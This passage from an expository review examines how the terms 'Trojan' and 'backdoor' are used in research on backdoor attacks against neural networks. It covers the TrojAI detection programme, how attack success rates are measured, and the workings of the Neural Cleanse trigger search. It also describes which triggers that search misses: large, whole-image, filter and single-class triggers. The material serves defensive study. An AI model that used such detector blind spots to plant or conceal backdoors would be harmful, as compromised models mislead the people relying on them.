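|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | Goldblum and colleagues, 2020 | "Trojan attack" is another name for a backdoor attack | A weakness that poisoning leaves in the model | Something in a test input that produces the attacker's chosen behaviour |
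| Synonyms | Hussain and colleagues, 2023 | A vulnerability that yields the attacker's prediction when a trigger is present | The same | A part of the input that the attacker has chosen, either new or already there |
| Synonyms by declaration, different things by definition | Vassilev and colleagues, 2025 | A malicious modification to a model | "Backdoor pattern": a change to a data sample | No entry of its own |
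| Double name | *TABOR*, 2019 | "Trojan backdoor": a hidden pattern in a network | The same | What an input needs to activate the hidden pattern, such as a sticky note |
| Backdoor attacks include trojaning | *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, 2020 | One method, for an attacker who can inspect or change the model | A hidden task in a model | A pixel pattern, a physical object or a feature of an unaltered input |
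| Trojan attack causes backdoor | Wang and colleagues, 2022 | An attack that induces a backdoor; also the thing it leaves behind | What makes the model misbehave when it meets the trigger | A signal, possibly with a pattern that only the attacker knows |
| Trojan attack causes backdoor | *Securing AI-based Healthcare Systems using Blockchain Technology*, 2022 | An attack that inserts a backdoor; also what sets it off | Something the attack inserts into the network | A specific pattern in the test sample |
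| A Trojan is a kind of backdoor | Reese and colleagues, 2026 | A malicious backdoor that somebody embedded on purpose | The wider term | A carefully crafted input |
| Different things | *Don't Trigger Me! A Triggerless Backdoor Attack Against Deep Neural Networks*, 2020 | One particular attack, later than *BadNets* | The general name for such attacks | Something other attacks use and this one does not |
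| Different things | NIST, 2024 | Malicious code or logic in software or hardware | "Backdoor pattern": a trigger pattern in a data sample | The pattern itself, such as a white square |
| Different things | *Deep Learning Model Security*, 2024 | Malicious software that looks useful | A hidden response that training puts into a model | A special pattern that the attacker embeds during training |

The definitions differ on what a trigger is at least as much as on what a Trojan is. In the stop-sign case, the trigger under Hussain and colleagues' definition is the yellow square, because the square is part of the input. Under Abad and colleagues' definition, it is the operation of pasting the square on. In their literature review, Reese and colleagues describe triggers as "carefully crafted inputs", which would make the whole photograph the trigger.

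*BELT* (2023), a paper on getting backdoors past defences, gives one of the clearer definitions. The trigger is part of the input, while the backdoor is a secret mapping in the model from triggers to target labels. By this definition, a sticker used as a trigger is not itself a backdoor.

No definition in the table reserves "Trojan trigger" for something added to an input and "backdoor trigger" for something that works wherever it appears. Some do not fit that distinction, since NIST defines a backdoor pattern as an alteration of a data sample, and Goldblum and colleagues give the backdoor attacker access to inputs.

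Wang and colleagues use "Trojan trigger" for attacks that Salem and colleagues call "Random Backdoor" and "Backdoor Generating Network". In those attacks the trigger can be any pattern anywhere in the image, which is close to what the proposal would call a backdoor trigger. Wang and colleagues' survey of Trojan attacks also includes a method by Dumford and colleagues in which the attacker can't modify the input and instead changes a face-recognition system's weights so that it admits certain people it should refuse.

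When published work uses "Trojan trigger" in a narrower sense, the term refers to attacks in which the attacker controls the model. Vassilev and colleagues use the phrase in that setting, and the attack by Liu, Ma and colleagues is the obvious precedent. The distinction concerns how the model was compromised, not whether an ordinary input could contain the trigger.

### A research programme called TrojAI

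The US programme TrojAI (short for "Trojans in Artificial Intelligence") did the most to give the term "Trojan" official standing. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, announced the programme to possible contractors in February 2019, published its call for proposals that May and started work in 2020. The first goal was to detect whether somebody had "trojaned" a model. In 2022 IARPA extended the programme to more kinds of model and to the removal of Trojans.

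NIST built the test models and ran the competition. Reese and colleagues count 19,264 trained models in the final data sets, about half of them with Trojans. The models range from tiny networks that play simple games to language models with up to 9 billion parameters. Research teams submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, which NIST ran on models the teams had never seen. A public website showed the scores. Teams outside the programme could also enter, and NIST released some of the models publicly.

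The programme's final report defines a Trojan twice, and only one of the definitions includes the attacker's intent. Both definitions make a Trojan a kind of backdoor, but neither comes with an example of a backdoor in a neural network that isn't a Trojan.

In practice, the report's choice of word depends largely on the chapter. The headings in the literature review use "backdoor" throughout. The chapter on test methods has sections on "Image Trojans", "Text Trojans" and "Cyber Trojans", followed by one on "Architecture Backdoors", in which the attacker alters the network's design. The chapter on removal is about "Mitigating Trojans". Many people from different teams wrote the report, which probably explains most of the variation.

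Both disputed phrases also appear. The literature review describes how "backdoor triggers" have progressed from causing simple misclassifications to making language models ignore their safeguards. The methods chapter mentions "trojan trigger inversion", the search for a pattern that would activate a Trojan. The wording varies by chapter and does not depend on whether somebody has to add the trigger.

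### Why the usage has not settled

The reasons for the differences in usage are partly guesswork, because the sources show how people use the words but seldom why. Research groups seem to have kept the vocabulary they started with, and some people who wrote the early papers stayed in the field. Shiqing Ma, who co-wrote *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, later belonged to one of TrojAI's research teams.

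The names of methods also keep both words in use. A researcher who compares a new detector with older work has to name BadNets, TrojanZoo or Meta Neural Trojan Detection, whatever word the rest of the paper uses. Vassilev and colleagues generally prefer "backdoor", but they write "Trojaned" when discussing Meta Neural Trojan Detection. In one short history, *You Are the Trigger* likewise credits Geigel with the first "hidden Trojan" and describes the papers that followed as work on backdoors.

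TrojAI must have reinforced the use of "Trojan", since anyone who uses its data sets or enters its competition repeatedly encounters the word. It can't have caused the split in terminology, because both words were already in use in 2017, before the programme began. It also hasn't displaced "backdoor", which still appears even in its own final report.

No organisation has required researchers to choose between the terms. Vassilev and colleagues state that NIST's guidance is voluntary and sets no legal standard. They acknowledge "notable differences in terminology" between communities and offer their definitions as a starting point. NIST's definitions have also changed over time. NIST (2019) released an earlier draft on terminology and withdrew it in March 2023, when the first draft of the present guide replaced it. In its call for comments on the new draft, NIST asked whether there was "new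 terminology that needs standardization".

NIST's influence looks limited even among its own staff. TrojAI's final report, which several of them co-authored, appeared ten months after the 2025 glossary and still defines a trojan as a backdoor in a neural network.

Researchers may also have little reason to care which term they use. When a paper defines its attack in a formula, readers can see what the attacker changes and what the trigger is, whichever term is in the title. People who read only the title or the glossary entry are the most likely to be misled, and they rarely review the papers.

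## What goes wrong in experiments when the terms are mixed?

If two papers use different definitions of a trigger or a successful attack, the same model can get very different scores. If they differ only in whether they write "Trojan" or "backdoor", the measurements stay the same.

### When is an attack a success?

Hussain and colleagues point to two conflicting attack success rates, which differ in which errors they count. Harel-Canada and colleagues subtract the accuracy on altered inputs from 1, which counts every wrong answer as a success. Yang and colleagues, who developed an attack called AFRAIDOOR, count only the answer the attacker chose.

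Suppose a tester gives a model 1,000 inputs with the trigger. The model gets 700 of them wrong, including 400 where it gives the attacker's chosen answer. The attack success rate is 70 per cent if every error counts and 40 per cent if only the chosen answer does. The higher figure may also include errors the trigger didn't cause. If the model gets 100 of the same inputs wrong without the trigger, the trigger has added 600 errors, not 700.

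The figure that matters depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who wants a car to drive past a stop sign may be content with any wrong answer, but one who wants to enter a building as a particular employee needs the system to identify them as that employee. With only two possible labels, such as "safe" and "unsafe", there is only one way to be wrong, so the definitions give the same figure as long as the test leaves out inputs that already belong to the target class.

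The choice also affects scores that build on the success rate. TrojAI ranked methods for repairing tampered models by their "fidelity", which Reese and colleagues define as

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}.$$

Suppose a repair to the invented model cuts the errors from 700 to 350 and the attacker's chosen answers from 400 to 40, while accuracy on ordinary inputs falls from 92 to 90 per cent. The repair's fidelity is 0.49 counting every error and 0.88 counting only the attacker's chosen answers. The same repair could therefore look mediocre in one paper and very good in another.

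Even a single paper can use both definitions. In *Neural Cleanse*, a 2019 paper on detecting backdoors, Wang, Yao and colleagues describe the success of BadNets as the share of triggered inputs that the network misclassifies, but they measure the success of their own attacks as the share that receive the target label. The difference hardly matters here, because their attacks reached the target label at least 97 per cent of the time, so the two measures could differ by at most three percentage points.

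### Which inputs belong in the test?

Suppose a classifier has ten classes and the tester has 100 pictures of each. The attacker has planted a trigger that always works on pictures from one source class and never on the others, and the classifier makes no other mistakes. The tester adds the trigger to some or all of the pictures.

| Pictures in the test | Number | Number given the target label | Attack success rate |
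|---|---|---|---|
| The source class | 100 | 100 | 100 per cent |
| Every class except the target | 900 | 100 | 11 |
| Every class | 1,000 | 200 | 20 |

The last figure includes the 100 pictures of the target class, which inflates it.

A tester who thinks a backdoor must work on any input will probably use the 900 pictures, and may dismiss the attack as a failure because it succeeds on only 11 per cent of them. Another tester, who thinks a trigger belongs to a source class, will report 100 per cent, and readers may assume the trigger is global. Both figures are correct, but they come from different sets of pictures, so the published results could seem to contradict each other even if the testers agree on everything the classifier does.

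### How Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger

A definition can also determine what a detector can find. Many detectors use trigger inversion, a search for an input pattern that would act as a trigger. *Neural Cleanse* is an early version of this method, and many later versions build on it.

Wang and colleagues define a backdoor as a hidden pattern in a network that causes unexpected behaviour if and only if somebody adds a specific trigger to the input. In a classifier, the trigger must send arbitrary inputs to one target label. They exclude the case where a network has learned to label Barack Obama's face as Bill Gates, and call it adversarial poisoning instead. Their definition would therefore also exclude the spy's face in *Neural Trojans* and the single whole photograph that Chen and colleagues use as a key.

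Their method relies on this definition to look for a label that an unusually small change can produce. If a patch of 16 pixels sends every picture to the label "speed limit", the smallest change that can do so covers at most 16 pixels. For a label that nobody has targeted, the smallest such change should be much larger.

It starts by treating one label, $y_t$, as the possible target. It then adjusts a mask $m$ and a pattern $p$ to make the following sum as small as possible over a set $X$ of clean pictures:

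$$\sum_{x \in X} \ell\bigl(y_t,\; f((1-m)\,x + m\,p)\bigr) + \lambda\,\lVert m \rVert_1.$$

The first term is large when the network gives $y_t$ a low probability, so reducing it raises that probability. The second term is the mask size, which is the sum of the values in the mask, and it penalizes large triggers. A solid patch of four by four pixels has a mask size of 16. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms, and the program adjusts it so that the network labels more than 99 per cent of the clean pictures as $y_t$ when the pattern is added.

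The program repeats the search for every label, which gives one candidate trigger and one mask size for each. It then has to decide whether any size is suspiciously small. If $s_i$ is the size for label $i$, the anomaly index is

$$\text{index}_i = \frac{|s_i - \text{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}},$$

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. The constant makes the result comparable to a number of standard deviations if the sizes follow a normal distribution. The method flags a label if its size is below the median and its index is above 2.

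Suppose a network has seven labels, and their candidate triggers have sizes 14, 80, 90, 100, 105, 110 and 125. The median size is 100. The distances from it are 86, 20, 10, 0, 5, 10 and 25, and their median is 10, which the method multiplies by 1.4826 to get about 14.8. The smallest candidate has an index of 86/14.8, or about 5.8, so the method flags its label. The next smallest has an index of about 1.3 and passes.

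Wang and colleagues tested six tampered networks and their untampered versions. The highest index was above 3 in every tampered network and below 2 in every untampered one. The method also wrongly flagged 23 ordinary labels in a tampered face-recognition network with 1,283 labels. This isn't surprising, because under a normal distribution about 2.3 per cent of ordinary labels would pass the threshold, or about 29 in a network of that size. That estimate is only a rough guide, though, since the untampered version of the same network had no flagged labels.

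The word "size" is also ambiguous. Wang and colleagues describe it as the number of pixels that the trigger replaces, but they calculate it as the sum of the mask values. These two measures can differ widely. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (Tao, Shen and colleagues, 2022) reports a network in which the Neural Cleanse search found a trigger that changed 725 of a picture's 1,024 pixels, many of them only slightly. If the mask were 0.05 at all 725 pixels, the trigger's size would be about 36 by the sum and 725 by the count. Tao and colleagues' own search found a trigger that changed 39 pixels and worked on 83 per cent of the pictures in the source class, compared with 66 per cent for the Neural Cleanse trigger.

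### Triggers that fall outside the search

The search can find only triggers that a small mask and a fixed pattern can represent. Wang and colleagues tested it on a road-sign network that takes pictures 32 pixels wide, using white squares of increasing size as triggers. The method missed squares larger than 14 by 14 pixels, or 196 pixels, because they were no longer much smaller than the candidate triggers for labels without a backdoor. A faint second image with a mask of 0.2 everywhere has a size of 0.2 × 1,024, or about 205, which is also past that limit. The method could still catch such a backdoor if the network also responded to a smaller trigger.

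A colour filter such as sepia causes a further problem because it changes each pixel according to its original colour, so no fixed pattern can reproduce the effect on every picture. Reese and colleagues note that TrojAI's whole-image filters challenge the assumption, common among detectors, that a trigger is a compact patch.

A trigger for a single source class fails a different requirement. In the example with ten classes, the planted pattern moves only 11 per cent of the pictures outside the target class, but the search requires more than 99 per cent. The search therefore has to find another pattern, probably a larger one, and the label may no longer stand out. Wang and colleagues call this a "partial" backdoor and suggest searching every pair of source and target labels instead. This worked in a test with handwritten digits, but it raises the number of searches from 10 to 90 for ten labels,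 and from 1,283 to more than 1.6 million for the face-recognition network. The original search on that network took 5.2 hours, so the larger one would take about nine months at the same speed per search. Wang and colleagues suggest that a more efficient procedure could avoid most of this time.

The search can still find some conditional triggers. A patch that works only in the bottom right corner of the picture is easy to represent, because the mask can cover that corner. A trigger that works only in red should also be possible to find, since the search chooses the colours. A patch that works only at the bottom left of a road sign is harder to represent if the sign's position changes from picture to picture.

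Reese and colleagues describe a later method, UNICORN, which searches for a transformation of the whole picture as well as a mask and a pattern. The triggers it reconstructed for eight kinds of attack worked 95.6 per cent of the time on average. The limits of *Neural Cleanse* therefore come more from its definition of a trigger than from the idea of searching for one.

New definitions can also cause confusion. Cheng, Liu and colleagues, in *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification* (2021), define a "feature space" attack as one in which the trigger's change to the input isn't constant, and they report that Neural Cleanse misses theirs. But an ordinary white patch also meets this definition, because setting pixels to 255 adds 115 to a pixel value of 140 and 105 to a value of 150. Readers therefore can't use the definition to determine which attacks a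 patch detector will miss.

### Which trigger did the repair remove?

A search for a trigger can find a pattern that works but differs from the one the attacker planted. In the networks that Wang and colleagues tampered with using the BadNets method, the reconstructed and planted triggers looked similar and were in the same place. In two face-recognition networks from the Trojaning attack, the reconstructed triggers looked different from the planted ones, were in different places and had much smaller masks. One mask had a size of 311, while the planted trigger covered 3,481 pixels.

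This difference can reverse a claim about safety. Wang and colleagues tried to repair one of these networks by switching off the 30 per cent of neurons in one layer that responded most strongly to the reconstructed trigger. That trigger's success rate fell to 10.1 per cent, but the planted trigger still worked 87.3 per cent of the time. If a paper reported only that "the trigger" now works 10 per cent of the time, the measurement would be real, but readers could wrongly conclude that the network was safe.

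The same experiments include a case where the name of the attack does matter. Wang and colleagues use "Trojan Attack" as the proper name of Liu, Ma and colleagues' method. They retrained all six tampered networks briefly on ordinary pictures without the trigger. In the four BadNets networks, the trigger still worked at least 93 per cent of the time. In one of the two Trojan Attack networks it worked 10.9 per cent of the time, and in the other it never worked. Wang and colleagues conclude that Trojan Attack models are much more sensitive to retraining. Someone who takes "Trojan" to mean any backdoor could easily think that retraining was effective on all six networks, when it failed on four.

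### How well trigger inversion did in TrojAI

TrojAI tested detectors on many more models. It scored them mainly by the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a detector gives a random tampered model a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Reese and colleagues list three teams' results under trigger inversion.

| Kind of model | Rounds | Lowest listed score | Highest listed score |
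|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 5 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Text models for single tasks | 5 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Object detectors | 2 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Agents in grid worlds | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Models for Android malware and network traffic | 2 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Large language models | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The programme's final report calls trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach", especially for the larger models in later rounds. The scores give this claim only qualified support. The list of scores seems to include only rounds in which the methods did acceptably. A perfect score in the language-model round is also less impressive than it sounds, because that round had just 12 test models.

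The term "trigger inversion" is also used loosely. The perfect scores appear to come from methods that don't search for a trigger. BAIT, one of the two language-model detectors, tries to reconstruct the text the attacker wants the model to produce, which its developers call "target inversion". The other looks for sequences the model has memorized unusually strongly. For the grid worlds, Reese and colleagues describe a detector that measures how sensitive an agent's decisions are to small changes in its observations, and they acknowledge that it doesn't explicitly invert a trigger. If these methods belong in a separate category, trigger inversion in the strict sense has a good record on pictures and text but no perfect rounds.

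Detectors also transferred poorly from one kind of model to another. ODSCAN, which was designed to scan object detectors, had an average accuracy of 0.94 on 594 models, while six scanners adapted from image classification reached 0.61. An object detector proposes many boxes, and each could be the trigger's target, so some existing scanners would have needed about 50 hours per model. The time limit in one round was 10 minutes. On language models, BAIT had an average area under the curve of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five older search methods. In both cases the team that built the new detector also adapted the older ones, so the comparison may favor the new method.

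Some models that take both a picture and a question have a backdoor that needs one key in the picture and another in the text. A method called TIJO, which searches for both keys together, raised the detection score on such models from 0.6 to 0.92, a result that bears directly on how to define a trigger.

### When is a detection a false alarm?

Reese and colleagues call false positives a major issue throughout the programme, despite the builders' efforts to make planted triggers stand out. Success rates alone weren't always enough to distinguish planted triggers from accidental weaknesses. In object detectors, patches found in untampered models could succeed more than half the time, while reconstructions of planted triggers often succeeded only 50 to 70 per cent of the time.

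One remedy, Ex-Ray, compares a candidate trigger with the ordinary differences between two classes. Suppose two people, Alex and Brian, differ only in their noses, and the trigger makes the network label Alex as Brian. Ex-Ray classifies the trigger as natural if it changes the same internal features that normally distinguish their noses, and as planted if it works through other features. Adding this check improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25 per cent.

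Such a pattern is a false alarm under some definitions of a backdoor but not others. Tao and colleagues call it a "natural backdoor". They found an 822-pixel pattern that made an untampered network trained on ImageNet classify 70 per cent of unseen pictures of loggerhead turtles as kangaroos. A scanner that flags this network has found a backdoor by their usage, but TrojAI's scoring would count the result as a false alarm.

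The definition of a trigger can considerably change a detector's published results. Suppose a scanner flags 90 of 100 tampered models and 20 of 100 untampered ones, and all 20 of those untampered models have a pattern that works as a trigger, though nobody planted it. If only planted triggers count, the false positive rate is 20 per cent and 82 per cent of the alarms are correct. If any working trigger counts, there are no false positives.

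### What a paper needs to state

Papers can avoid these problems without settling what "Trojan" and "backdoor" mean, as long as they state exactly what the attacker can do and what the trigger is. In TrojAI, for example, all the detectors in a round faced the same hidden models, so their scores are comparable whichever word the final report uses. *Neural Cleanse* treats the words as synonyms, but its definition is precise enough for a reader to work out which triggers the method will miss.

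This view is right about experiments, provided that authors give the details and readers read them. The abstract of *Neural Cleanse* presents a "robust and generalizable" defence against backdoor attacks, and only the later pages show how narrow a class of attacks it covers. Hussain and colleagues recommend describing a trigger under six aspects, including its size, whether it varies and at which stage of training it enters the model. These are useful, but none records which inputs the trigger works on once the model is in use. A fuller statement would include the following.

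| Detail | What to state |
|---|---|
| Attacker's access | Training data, training code or finished weights, and at which stage |
| Poisoning | The share of training examples altered, how the attacker chose them, and whether their labels changed |
| Trigger | The exact pattern or property, whether it varies, and its size with the measure used |
| How it gets into the input | An edited file, an object in the scene, or a feature already there |
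| Where it works | The classes, positions and colours tested, including those where it should fail |
| Target behaviour | One label, a different label for each class, any error, or a rule for judging free text |
| Success rate | What counts as a success, which inputs are in the test, and whether a filter has already removed some |
| Comparison | The same test on an untampered model, and on the tampered model without the trigger |
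| Detection | What the defender has access to, the threshold for an alarm, and whether unplanted triggers count |
| Repair | Whether the final test used the planted trigger or a reconstructed one |

A paper can state most of this in a few sentences. For an invented road-sign attack, it might state that the attacker controls the training data, pastes a solid yellow square of 16 pixels at the bottom of 10 per cent of the stop signs and relabels them "speed limit". With the square in place, the network labels 190 of 200 new stop signs as speed limits, but only 4 of 200 warning signs. An untampered network given the same signs labels 1 stop sign and no warning signs as speed limits.
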